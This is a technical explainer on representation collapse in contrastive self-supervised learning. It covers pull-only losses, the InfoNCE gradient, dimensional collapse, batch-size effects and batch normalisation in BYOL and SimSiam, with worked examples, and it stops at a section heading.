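# Contrastive repulsion within mini-batches: how it prevents representation collapse and why it separates similar samples

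## What is representation collapse, and why does matching pairs alone allow it?

Representation collapse is a training failure in which a neural network that should describe its inputs gives them all the same description, or descriptions that differ in only a few respects. It mainly affects joint-embedding self-supervised learning, a family of methods that train a network on unlabelled data by rewarding matching outputs for related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph. These methods supply features for image recognition, medical imaging and agents that learn to act from camera images. But a network can produce matching outputs without extracting anything from its inputs, and many of the field's techniques are designed to prevent this.

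An encoder is a network f that turns an input x, such as a grid of pixels, into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the embedding z = f(x). Contrastive methods usually scale the embedding to length one, which places it on the surface of a sphere. Two embeddings z and z′ then differ only in direction, and the usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, called cosine similarity. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. For vectors of length one, cosine similarity equals the dot product z · z′, and the squared distance between them equals 2 − 2 z · z′, so raising the similarity is equivalent to shrinking the distance.

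*Contrastive Representation Learning* (Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton, 2020) describes a common design in which a small network called a projection head sits on top of the main network. The training loss acts on the head's output, but practitioners discard the head after training and keep the main network. Collapse can therefore damage the head's output and the main network's output to different degrees.

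Each training step uses a mini-batch (or batch) of samples from the dataset, often a few hundred. A positive pair is two inputs whose embeddings the loss pulls together. Wang and Isola (2020) note in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that these are typically two random crops of the same image. A negative pair is two inputs whose embeddings the loss pushes apart, usually crops of two different images in the batch. Neither kind of pair requires labels.

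Researchers usually test the trained network with linear evaluation. They freeze the network, fit a linear classifier to its embeddings using labels, and measure accuracy on images held out from training. The classifier does well if the classes lie in separate regions of the embedding space. If every image has the same embedding, it can only guess, which gives an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes.

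### The loss that only pulls

Suppose a batch holds B images, and let zᵢ and zᵢ′ be the embeddings of two crops of image i. The simplest loss that rewards matching is the average shortfall of their similarity from 1:

L = (1/B) Σᵢ (1 − zᵢ · zᵢ′)

Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) use a term of this form inside a larger loss in *IConE* and point out that on its own it would send all outputs to a single point. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so no term of the sum can be negative. If the encoder returns the same unit vector c for every input, each term equals 1 − c · c = 0, so the loss is at its minimum.

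A batch contains two crops of a cat photograph and two of a truck photograph, and an encoder maps each crop to a direction in a plane. Before training, the encoder might place the cat crops at 0° and 60° and the truck crops at 90° and 150°. The crops in each positive pair are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and the loss, one minus the cosine, is also 0.5. Training might move both cat crops to 0° and both truck crops to 90°, which reduces the loss to 0 and leaves the similarity of cat to truck at 0. But training could also move all four crops to 45°. The loss would still fall to 0, but the similarity of cat to truck would be 1, and no classifier could tell from the embeddings which photograph a crop came from. The four crops form six pairs, but the loss includes only the two positive pairs. Because it omits the four pairs that join a cat crop to a truck crop, it is the same for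 the useful encoder and the useless one.

On real images, the collapsed solution has an advantage over one that keeps different images apart. A network can bring the matching loss to zero if its last layer ignores the input and returns a fixed bias. To match crops while keeping different images apart, it must learn to recognize that an ear and a paw come from the same photograph. When two crops share little content, an informative encoder will generally not bring the loss to zero.

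Experiments confirm that training on matching pairs alone does lead to collapse. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained a network on ImageNet with only positive pairs, with and without a safeguard that blocks the gradient through one member of each pair, and kept everything else the same. Without the safeguard, the loss quickly dropped to its minimum and the outputs became constant. Linear evaluation accuracy was 0.1%, compared with 67.7% with the safeguard.

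### Complete and dimensional collapse

In complete collapse, every input receives the same embedding, so embeddings plotted in a plane would all fall on a single point. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) drew attention to a milder form, dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary but occupy only a few of the available dimensions, as when points in a plane all fall on a line.

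Hua and colleagues produced both forms of collapse on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used 128-dimensional embeddings and a loss that only reduced the squared distance between positive pairs. They compared this loss alone with two variants. One rescaled each output dimension to unit variance over the batch, which is batch normalisation, and the other also removed the correlations between dimensions.

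| Variant | Standard deviation per dimension | Average correlation between dimensions | Training loss | Linear evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-only loss | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| With unit variance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
| With unit variance and no correlation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

The loss is lowest where the accuracy is worst, so a practitioner who watched only the loss would pick the collapsed network. The middle row shows dimensional collapse, in which each of the 128 dimensions varies as much as desired, but they are almost perfectly correlated and together carry little more information than a single number. The collapsed network in the top row still reaches 35.44%, compared with 10% for guessing, evidently because the layers below the output held some information about the images, as even an untrained network's layers do. Hua and colleagues explain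 the harm through the gradient, which nearly vanishes once all outputs coincide and so stops improving those layers.

Since the loss doesn't reveal collapse, researchers check the embeddings themselves, most simply by measuring the variance of each dimension across a batch, which goes to zero under complete collapse. The embeddings should have length one for this check, because otherwise a network could shrink all its outputs and look collapsed while their directions still differed. The squares of the d coordinates of such a vector add up to 1, so if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which serves as a healthy value for comparison. Chen and He measured a standard deviation close to this in their working network and zero in the collapsed one. They also caution against inferring collapse from poor accuracy, because a network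 whose training diverges also scores at chance level.

Variance doesn't detect dimensional collapse, as the middle row of the table shows, and neither does the second common check, the average cosine similarity between unrelated samples. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) computes this average over 2,048 held-out samples. As embeddings collapse onto one direction, the average rises to 1 and the spread around it shrinks to 0. But if half the embeddings were at one point of the sphere and half at the opposite point, the average would be close to 0 even though the embeddings used only one dimension.

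A high average similarity can also mislead if all embeddings share a large common component and the informative differences are small by comparison. This is apparently normal at the start of training. *SADL* (2026) reports that such a component dominates the encoder's output from initialisation, and that a projection head with batch normalisation hides it. The head's output can then look healthy while the differences between the encoder's outputs shrink, so it helps to measure both. In the paper's experiments on models that predict the effects of actions, five of ten random seeds collapsed until the training constrained the encoder directly.

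Dimensional collapse calls for a measure of rank, the number of independent directions that the embeddings span. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, collected the 128-dimensional embeddings of the ImageNet validation images, computed their covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

where z̄ is the mean embedding, and sorted its singular values, which give the amount of variation along each independent direction. A number of them had dropped to zero. The network in question was SimCLR, a contrastive method with plenty of negative pairs, so protection against complete collapse does not carry over to the dimensional kind.

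Counting the nonzero singular values is too brittle in practice, because rounding errors turn zeros into tiny positive numbers. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, therefore use an effective rank. They arrange the embeddings as the rows of a matrix, divide each of its singular values σₖ by their sum to get shares pₖ (plus a tiny constant for numerical stability), and compute

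effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If their shares of the total are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.18, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Some authors apply the formula to the covariance matrix instead, which can give a different result. If every input has the same nonzero embedding, the matrix of embeddings has rank 1, but the covariance matrix has rank 0 because covariance subtracts the mean.

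Across 110 models from five training methods, Garrido and colleagues found that a high effective rank was necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy on later tasks. They advise comparing it only between runs of the same method. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) hypothesizes that a high rank is not sufficient because the measure counts every direction of high variance, including those that carry no information about the classes. Embeddings can fill the whole space even when many of them lie close to samples from other classes.

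### What rules out the constant solution

There are four main remedies, the first three of which Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, lists as the standard families.

- Negative pairs add a push between different samples, most often through a loss called InfoNCE, so that a constant output no longer minimises the loss.
- Batch statistics work on the batch as a whole, through a penalty or a normalisation that keeps the variance of the embeddings up and, in some methods, their correlations down.
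- An asymmetric architecture treats the two members of a pair differently, as in BYOL, where one branch predicts the output of a slowly changing copy of itself; the constant solution still exists, but training tends not to arrive at it.
- A second training signal, such as a reward to predict, gives the encoder a task that identical embeddings cannot serve.

### The same trap in reinforcement learning

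Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the subject, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a partial one, such as a camera image. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through as it acts. A rollout is a run of the policy that produces a trajectory, in the real environment or inside a learned model of it, though many authors use the word for the trajectory itself.

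Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw a batch for each training step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for it. The agent can learn from each experience several times, and the samples in a batch are less correlated because they need not come from adjacent moments.

In reinforcement learning, the positive pair is often two consecutive states rather than two crops of an image. The agent embeds the current state as zₜ, and a second network g predicts the next embedding from zₜ and the action aₜ, with the loss ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖². If the encoder maps every state to the same constant and g also returns that constant, the loss is zero. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this an apparent defect of the whole approach and attributes the approach's practical success to the details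 of the optimisation.

Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2025), in *JEPA for RL*, observed collapse on Cart Pole, a classic task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, here from images alone. They used the asymmetric remedy, training the encoder to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. The encoder still collapsed when trained on that prediction alone. The variance across the batch kept falling (they count values below 10⁻⁷ as collapse) and the agent learned nothing, though some runs recovered with longer training. When the losses of the agent's decision-making networks also trained the encoder, the embeddings kept a reasonable variance and the agent learned fastest of all versions tested. A penalty on low batch variance also prevented collapse, but learning was much slower. The experiment covers only one small task with five runs per version, but it shows that an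 asymmetric design doesn't always prevent collapse, even though, as Murphy notes, theorists have proved that it does for linear encoders.

### Spreading out, but which samples?

Wang and Isola name two properties that a good set of embeddings needs. Alignment means that positive pairs lie close together, and uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. The constant encoder has perfect alignment but no uniformity, so a remedy for collapse has to add something like uniformity.

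If the batch with the cat and the truck also contains a photograph of another cat, the two cats should, for most purposes, end up closer to each other than to the truck. Alignment does not ensure this, because it only pulls together crops of the same photograph. Uniformity does not ensure it either, because swapping the embeddings of the second cat and the truck would leave the batch spread just as evenly over the sphere. The same applies to two neighbouring frames of one trajectory, unless the method pairs them. A method that spreads samples out therefore needs another source of information about which ones should stay close.

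## How does pushing apart the other samples in a batch prevent collapse?

Contrastive losses prevent collapse by including pairs of different images, which a pull-only loss leaves out. InfoNCE is the most common of these losses, and its best-known version is the one used in SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020).

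SimCLR draws a batch of B images and makes two altered versions of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, which gives 2B crops. Each crop serves once as the anchor. Its positive is the other crop of the same image, and its negatives are the remaining 2(B − 1) crops. A batch of 8,192 images therefore supplies 16,382 negatives for every anchor without a separate search.

### The InfoNCE loss and its gradient

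Let z be the anchor's embedding, z⁺ that of its positive, and z₁, z₂, … those of its negatives, all scaled to length one. Write s₊ = z · z⁺ and sⱼ = z · zⱼ for the cosine similarities, and τ for the temperature, a positive number that divides them. The loss for this anchor is

ℓ = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

and the loss for the batch is the average over all anchors. Le-Khac and colleagues read the formula as a classification problem with one correct answer among all the candidates. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the candidates' similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. Call the positive's share p₊ and the share of negative j pⱼ. The loss is zero only if p₊ is 1, which would leave nothing for the negatives.

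To find the gradient, split the logarithm of the fraction into a difference:

ℓ = −s₊/τ + log (exp(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ))

Differentiating with respect to each similarity gives

∂ℓ/∂s₊ = −(1 − p₊)/τ  and  ∂ℓ/∂sⱼ = pⱼ/τ

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the similarity to the positive and lowers the similarity to every negative, each in proportion to its share. Since the shares add up to 1, the pull on the positive is exactly as strong as all the pushes on the negatives together, as Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. The effect on the anchor itself follows from the same two derivatives. Before rescaling to length one, a training step moves it in the direction

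(1/τ) Σⱼ pⱼ (z⁺ − zⱼ)

that is, away from each negative and towards the positive.

InfoNCE weights each negative by how close it is relative to the others, and this matters in practice. Chen and colleagues compared it with two older contrastive losses that lack this weighting. In linear evaluation on ImageNet, InfoNCE reached 63.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% and 50.9% for the older losses. Explicitly selecting close negatives raised those two to 57.9% and 57.5%, so the weighting seems to explain a good part of the gap. The temperature sets how strongly the push concentrates on the closest negatives.

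### A worked example

Suppose a batch holds four images and we compare each anchor only with the second crop of each image. Each anchor then has four candidates, one positive and three negatives. The temperature is 0.5.

| Arrangement | Cosine to positive | Cosines to negatives | Positive's share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Partly separated | 0.8 | 0.6, 0, −0.4 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
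| Evenly separated | 1 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

Under collapse, all four candidates are equally similar to the anchor, so each has a share of 1/4 and the InfoNCE loss is log 4 = 1.386 at any temperature. The pull-only loss would be zero in both rows, but the InfoNCE loss is about seven times higher in the top row, where the representations have collapsed.

In the middle row, the negatives at cosines 0.6, 0 and −0.4 have shares of 0.34, 0.10 and 0.05. Dividing these shares by the temperature gives pushes of 0.68, 0.21 and 0.09, which add up to the pull of 0.98 on the positive. The closest negative is therefore pushed about seven times as hard as the most distant one.

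An anchor could reduce its own loss further, to 0.05, if all three negatives sat directly opposite it, at cosine −1. But the three negatives would then coincide, and each would have a loss of 1.10 as an anchor. The average loss over the four samples would be 0.84, compared with 0.19 for the even arrangement. Repulsion spreads out the whole batch because every sample serves as an anchor.

### A bad solution, but not an impossible one

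If every embedding is the same vector, each difference z⁺ − zⱼ is zero, so the pushes and the pull cancel, the gradient vanishes, and training stays where it is. Repulsion therefore makes collapse a bad solution, but still a possible one. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025) prove in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* that the gradient also vanishes when all embeddings lie on a single line through the origin, even if some point in opposite directions.

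An earlier version of that work, *Preventing Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes (CLOP)* (Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón, 2024), called these points local minima, which is too strong for identical embeddings. If the three negatives in the example move from cosine 1 to 0.99 while the positive stays at 1, the loss falls from 1.386 to 1.371. Complete collapse is an unstable equilibrium, so training moves away from it once the embeddings differ slightly. A network with random initial weights rarely starts exactly there, so repulsion normally has some differences to enlarge. It enlarges them slowly at first because the push is proportional to the differences.

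A second training signal can move the embeddings out of exact collapse, where InfoNCE contributes no gradient. *REFINE* (2026), a method for representing vehicle routes from GPS records, combines InfoNCE with a decoder that reconstructs each route from its embedding. At exact collapse, the decoder can do no better than output the average route, but its errors differ from route to route and move the embeddings in different directions. The paper's proof assumes that the decoder responds to changes in the embedding and that the encoder is flexible enough to make those changes.

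*The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) explains the effect of negatives through the mean of all embeddings. This mean has length 1 under complete collapse and length 0 when the embeddings balance around the centre of the sphere. Near collapse, the negatives push on each anchor almost equally, so together they drive it away from the mean, and the mean becomes shorter. According to the paper, InfoNCE remains stable as long as the mean stays short.

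### Alignment and uniformity

A short mean is not enough for a good representation, because it also occurs when half the embeddings sit at one point of the sphere and half at the opposite point. Wang and Isola therefore measure uniformity with a function that penalises close pairs much more than it rewards distant ones:

L_uniform = log E[ exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) ]

Here x and y are independent random samples, E is the average over them, and t is a positive constant. Lower values mean a more even spread. With t = 2, the value is 0 for the collapsed encoder, −0.69 for the two opposite points, and −1.37 for four embeddings at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The average cosine over all pairs, including each embedding paired with itself, is 0 for both the opposite points and the tetrahedron, so it does not distinguish them.

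A loss that pushes equally on every negative has the same weakness, because the negatives affect it only through the sum of their cosines. InfoNCE turns into this loss as the temperature goes to infinity. Wang and Liu got clearly worse results when they trained with it than with ordinary InfoNCE.

The measure of alignment is the average distance between the members of a positive pair, raised to a chosen power. Wang and Isola prove that InfoNCE combines the two properties when the number of negatives M is large. After subtracting log M, the loss approaches

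−(1/τ) E[f(x) · f(x′)] + E[ log E[ exp(f(x) · f(x⁻)/τ) ] ]

where x and x′ form a positive pair and x⁻ is a random negative, over which the inner average runs. Perfect alignment minimises the first term. An encoder that spreads its outputs perfectly evenly over the sphere minimises the second, if such an encoder exists. The difference from this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so a hundred times as many negatives bring the loss about ten times closer to it.

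No encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment places all crops of an image at one point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly. The two properties are still good targets. Training directly on measures of alignment and uniformity instead of InfoNCE gave comparable or better results on image and text tasks.

### The even arrangement for a finite dataset

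For finitely many samples, the counterpart of an even spread is a regular simplex, in which all embeddings are equally far from each other. Suppose n samples have embeddings of length one. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

0 ≤ ‖Σᵢ zᵢ‖² = n + Σ_{i≠j} zᵢ · zⱼ

The last sum has n(n − 1) terms, so the average cosine between different samples is at least −1/(n − 1). The exponential in InfoNCE raises the loss more for a close pair than it lowers it for a distant one, so the loss is lowest when every pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1). Two embeddings then point in opposite directions, three point 120° apart, and four form a tetrahedron with cosines of −1/3. The bottom row of the worked example is therefore the best any encoder can do with four images.

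*On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a broad class of contrastive losses. The proof assumes full-batch training, in which one batch holds the entire dataset, and an embedding with at least n − 1 dimensions for n samples. Real training rarely meets either condition. For example, ImageNet has more than a million training images, and SimCLR's embedding has 128 dimensions. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023) finds the optimum for one case with too few dimensions but leaves the general case open. If there are twice as many samples as dimensions and the embeddings come in opposite pairs, the best arrangement sets every pair at right angles to all the others.

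In the simplex arrangement, two photographs of cats are as far apart as a photograph of a cat and one of a truck. Real encoders don't fully reach this arrangement, partly because a network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs. The remaining differences in distance account for much of what makes contrastive embeddings useful.

Some losses push negative pairs further apart than in the simplex. Lee and colleagues show that if the average cosine of negative pairs falls below −1/(n − 1), the average cosine of positive pairs must fall below 1 by at least the same amount, so the two crops of an image can no longer coincide. This can happen with a sigmoid loss, which scores each pair separately instead of computing shares, when its settings give negatives too much weight. With such losses, it helps to include negative pairs among the first crops of different images and among the second crops,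 as well as pairs that mix the two.

### Samples that never share a batch

InfoNCE separates only samples that meet in a batch. Lee and colleagues work out the consequences for a dataset of n samples that someone divides once into fixed batches of m. At the optimum all positive pairs still coincide, and the average cosine of negative pairs is still −1/(n − 1). But the cosines now differ from pair to pair, with a variance between

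(n − m) / ((m − 1)(n − 1)²)  and  n(n − m) / ((m − 1)(n − 1)²)

Both bounds rise as the batches shrink, and both are zero when m = n. Lee and colleagues call this excessive separation in mini-batches.

Suppose samples 1 and 2 form one fixed batch and samples 3 and 4 form another. Each batch forms its own simplex, which for two samples means opposite directions, with cosine −1. The loss does not constrain the angle between the two resulting lines. If they are perpendicular, the four pairs that cross between batches have cosine 0, and the variance of the cosines over all six pairs is 2/9, the lower bound. If the lines coincide, samples 1 and 3 might share one embedding and samples 2 and 4 the opposite one. The variance is then 8/9, the upper bound, and the encoder has merged samples 1 and 3 without increasing the loss.

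For any batch size m, every pair within a batch has cosine −1/(m − 1). The embeddings of each batch add up to zero, so pairs from different batches have an average cosine of 0. The average gap between the two kinds of pairs is therefore 1 for batches of two, but only about 0.03 for batches of 32. Individual pairs from different batches can still have any cosine.

Lee and colleagues also compare how strongly InfoNCE pushes negative pairs apart at different batch sizes. For the same embeddings, the gradient on a given negative pair is larger in a smaller batch because fewer candidates share the softmax probability. In a collapsed batch, each candidate's share is 1/4 if there are four candidates and 1/2 if there are two. However, two given samples appear in the same batch less often when batches are small.

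Varying the batches removes the problem in theory. Cho and colleagues prove that the average loss over all possible batches of a given size has the same optimum as the full-batch loss if the number of samples is at most one more than the number of dimensions. For example, four samples can form six different batches of two. Training on all six makes the tetrahedron optimal again, but leaving out even one makes a different arrangement optimal. A real dataset has too many possible batches to train on them all, but practitioners usually reshuffle the data before each pass through it, so any two samples can eventually appear in the same batch. This safeguard weakens if the same samples keep appearing together, as neighbouring states may in reinforcement learning.

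Lee and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using randomly drawn batches. They trained SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2 and measured the variance of the cosines between negative pairs. They then repeated the training with an auxiliary loss, the average over negative pairs of (zᵢ · zⱼ′ + 1/(n − 1))², which pulls the cosine of every negative pair towards −1/(n − 1), its value in the simplex.

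| Batch size | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance with SimCLR | 0.1649 | 0.1505 | 0.1444 | 0.1404 | 0.1396 |
| Variance with auxiliary loss | 0.1008 | 0.0952 | 0.0929 | 0.0921 | 0.0917 |

The variance rises as the batch shrinks, as the theorem predicts, but only by 18% from the largest batch to the smallest. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, the theorem's upper bound is about 0.032 with batches of 32 and 0.002 with batches of 512. Most of the measured variance must come from something else, such as real similarities between images or training that stops short of the optimum. The theorem also assumes fixed batches, but these were reshuffled, which is another reason not to attribute the whole trend to it.

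The auxiliary loss reduced the variance at every batch size and improved classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most clearly with small batches. It also made accuracy less sensitive to the temperature. But it acts equally on variance from how samples happen to be batched and variance from real similarity, such as a high cosine similarity between two cat images. Lee and colleagues warn that it may suppress differences that reflect meaningful structure.

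### Does a larger batch help?

Larger batches should help because they supply more negatives, which bring InfoNCE closer to the limit in which it measures uniformity. Chen and colleagues varied the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images and found that large batches had a clear advantage after 100 epochs of training. The gaps shrank or disappeared with longer training, provided that the batches were random each time. This agrees with the result on all possible batches, since longer training also places more pairs of samples in the same batch.

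A larger batch also mainly saved training time in a more recent, small-scale experiment. *Graph Data Augmentation via Contrastive Generator Inversion (DCBA)* (2026) estimates the parameters of a program that generates graphs. Doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 raised the average share of variance explained from 0.72 to 0.74 after 20 epochs, but most of that advantage had disappeared by epoch 50.

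Large batches also dilute the push on any one negative. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) trains models to distinguish inputs that combine the same parts in different ways, using hard negatives that closely resemble the positive. The gradient on the hard negative was more than 0.32 times as large as the pull on the positive with batches of 256, but less than 0.2 times as large with batches of 1,024. Yet going back to the smaller batch lowered general visual performance by a relative 2.16%, so the many ordinary negatives evidently still helped.

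For some data, accuracy falls once the batch passes a certain size. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) trained on motion-sensor recordings with batches of 32 to 512. Accuracy peaked at 128 or 256 on most of the four datasets. On HARTH it fell from 90.33% at 128 to 84.63% at 512, while on SKODA it rose across the whole range. The paper attributes the decline to a growing proportion of negatives that show the same activity as the anchor. This explanation looks incomplete, because in random batches the number of such negatives grows with batch size but their proportion stays about the same.

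### Dimensional collapse despite repulsion

Jing and colleagues trace the dimensional collapse that they found in SimCLR to two causes, which they analyse in simplified networks without nonlinear layers.

One cause is strong augmentation, meaning heavy random alteration of the crops. For an encoder with a single weight matrix W, so that z = Wx, InfoNCE changes the weights at the rate

dW/dt = W (Σ₀ − Σ₁)

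where Σ₀ is a weighted covariance of the differences between samples and Σ₁ a weighted covariance of the differences that augmentation creates between two versions of one sample. Along a direction in which augmentation changes the inputs more than the samples differ from each other, the pull is stronger than the push, and the weights shrink towards zero. In a simulation with 16-dimensional inputs, Jing and colleagues added noise to eight of the dimensions. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of W vanished, and the embedding lost the corresponding dimensions.

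The other cause operates even under mild augmentation, if the network has more than one layer. Consider two weight matrices in sequence. During training their directions of variation line up, and the singular value σ₁ of the first matrix along a shared direction v then grows at the rate

dσ₁/dt = σ₁ σ₂² · vᵀ(Σ₀ − Σ₁)v

where σ₂ is the matching singular value of the second matrix, which grows by the same formula with the roles exchanged. The growth is proportional to the present size, so directions that start large pull ahead and directions that start small stay behind. The embeddings end up with most of their variation in a few dimensions, although repulsion acts in all of them.

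The projection head protects the main network from much of this damage. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a head, the main network's output suffered dimensional collapse, but with a head it did not. Chen and colleagues measured the loss of information by training a small classifier to predict how far SimCLR's augmentation had rotated an image. The classifier was right 67.6% of the time using the main network's output, but only 25.6% of the time using the head's output, barely better than the 25% expected from random guessing.

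Dimensional collapse also appears in later experiments with SimCLR. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) compared SimCLR with a probabilistic variant on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The variant had a flatter spectrum of singular values on both datasets and almost twice as many dominant dimensions on CIFAR-100, so SimCLR had left usable dimensions unused.

### When repulsion overshoots

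Repulsion can even cause collapse if the training steps are too large. Suppose two embeddings are 40° apart. Each training step subtracts η times their mean from both, where η acts as the learning rate, and then rescales them to length one.

With η = 0.5, one step widens the angle from 40° to 72°. With η = 1, the common component disappears and the embeddings point in opposite directions, which is ideal. With η = 2, the common component changes sign but keeps its size, so the embeddings end up 40° apart again on the other side of the circle. With η = 3, the reversed component is twice as large as the original, and the angle shrinks to about 21°, then to about 10° after the next step. Each embedding moves away from the other, but both overshoot the centre in the same direction, and rescaling then brings them closer together.

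Li and colleagues (2024) derive a similar learning-rate threshold, slightly above 2, for a loss that adds up the cosines between embeddings. For 30 embeddings in 100 dimensions, they predicted a threshold of 2.03. Training at a learning rate of 2.0 spread the embeddings out, while a rate of 2.1 collapsed them onto a single dimension.

With InfoNCE, the safe range of learning rates depends on the temperature τ, since the gradient contains the factor 1/τ. Li and colleagues simulated 50 points in 50 dimensions at a temperature of 0.1, with the positive pairs already merged. Learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 spread the points, and a rate of 1 collapsed them onto one dimension. According to their analysis, the best rate for keeping the mean vector short is about τ/2, which is 0.05 in this simulation.

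These numbers apply to steps taken directly on the embeddings, not to a network's learning rate, which scales updates to its weights. SimCLR's standard recipe uses a learning rate of 4.8 without collapsing. Li and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet at learning rates from 0.1 to 10, and reported that embeddings trained with ordinary contrastive losses collapsed at 10. But they inferred this from a drop in classification accuracy, which is not a reliable sign of collapse. The simulations show that repulsion can collapse embeddings when it overshoots, but it is less certain how often this happens in real networks.

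## Does batch normalisation push samples apart without negative pairs?

InfoNCE separates samples by comparing them in pairs. Batch normalisation, a layer used to speed up neural network training, makes each sample's output depend on the other samples in the batch, though it doesn't compare pairs. Some researchers have therefore suspected that it acts as a hidden form of contrast in methods without negative pairs.

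### What the layer computes

Take one coordinate of a layer's output, and let u₁, …, uₙ be its values for the n samples of a batch. Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, break the calculation into recentring and rescaling:

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ,  σ = √((1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − μ)²),  ûᵢ = (uᵢ − μ)/σ

The layer does this separately for every coordinate. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, then multiply the normalised value by a learned scale and add a learned offset.

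Unless all the inputs are equal, the squares of the normalised values ûᵢ add up to n, so the values have variance 1 and cannot all be the same. For example, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02. In a batch of two, the outputs are −1 and 1 however similar the inputs are, as long as they differ. But the layer can only enlarge existing differences. If all the inputs are equal, uᵢ − μ is zero for every sample and the output is constant.

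Replacing the 2.2 in the first batch with 5 moves the first sample's output from −1.22 to −0.74, although its input is still 2.0. The outputs of the first two samples, which were 1.22 apart, are now 0.07 apart. Normalisation fixes the spread of the whole batch, but the distance between two samples depends on what else the batch contains. This matters for batches of nearly identical states in reinforcement learning.

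The derivative of one sample's output with respect to another sample's input is

∂ûᵢ/∂uⱼ = −(1 + ûᵢûⱼ)/(nσ)  for i ≠ j

Raising the value of sample j therefore lowers the output for sample i, unless the two lie far out on opposite sides of the mean. The effect is stronger when σ is small, that is, when the samples are similar. Shifting all the inputs by the same amount, or shrinking them all towards their mean, leaves the output unchanged, so the loss gives the inputs no gradient in those directions.

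This protection covers only the layer's own output, so a later layer can still return the same value for every sample. In *VICReg*, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) trained a network on matching pairs alone, and it collapsed despite batch normalisation in the hidden layers of its head. Batch normalisation also treats each coordinate separately, so all coordinates can carry the same information, as they nearly did in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Hua and colleagues.

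### BYOL and SimSiam

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a method that matched or outperformed the best methods of its time without using negative pairs. This led researchers to suspect that BYOL contrasted samples in some hidden way.

BYOL trains an online network to predict the output of a target network. Both have an encoder and a projection head of the same design, and the online network adds a small predictor network q on top. The online network turns one crop of an image into an embedding z and then a prediction q(z), while the target network turns another crop of the same image into an embedding z′. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between q(z) and z′.

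Gradient descent changes only the online network. The target's weights ξ follow the online weights θ as a slow average, typically

ξ ← 0.996 ξ + 0.004 θ

after each step. If the online weights stood still, the target would need about 170 steps to close half the gap.

SimSiam, the method of Chen and He, has no slow average. One network embeds both crops, the predictor acts on one embedding, and a stop-gradient makes the training treat the other embedding as a constant. The loss adds up both assignments of roles:

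L = −½ cos(q(z), stop(z′)) − ½ cos(q(z′), stop(z))

This stop-gradient prevented collapse in their ImageNet experiment. BYOL can also work without the slow average. Chen and He cite a version that reached 66.9% on ImageNet after its designers removed the average and raised the predictor's learning rate tenfold.

Without a predictor, the stop-gradient doesn't change the direction of training. If q returned its input unchanged, the gradients of the two halves of L would add up to half the gradient of the pull-only loss. Even with a predictor, the constant solution gives both methods the lowest possible loss, so something in the training process must keep them from reaching it.

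### The case for implicit contrast

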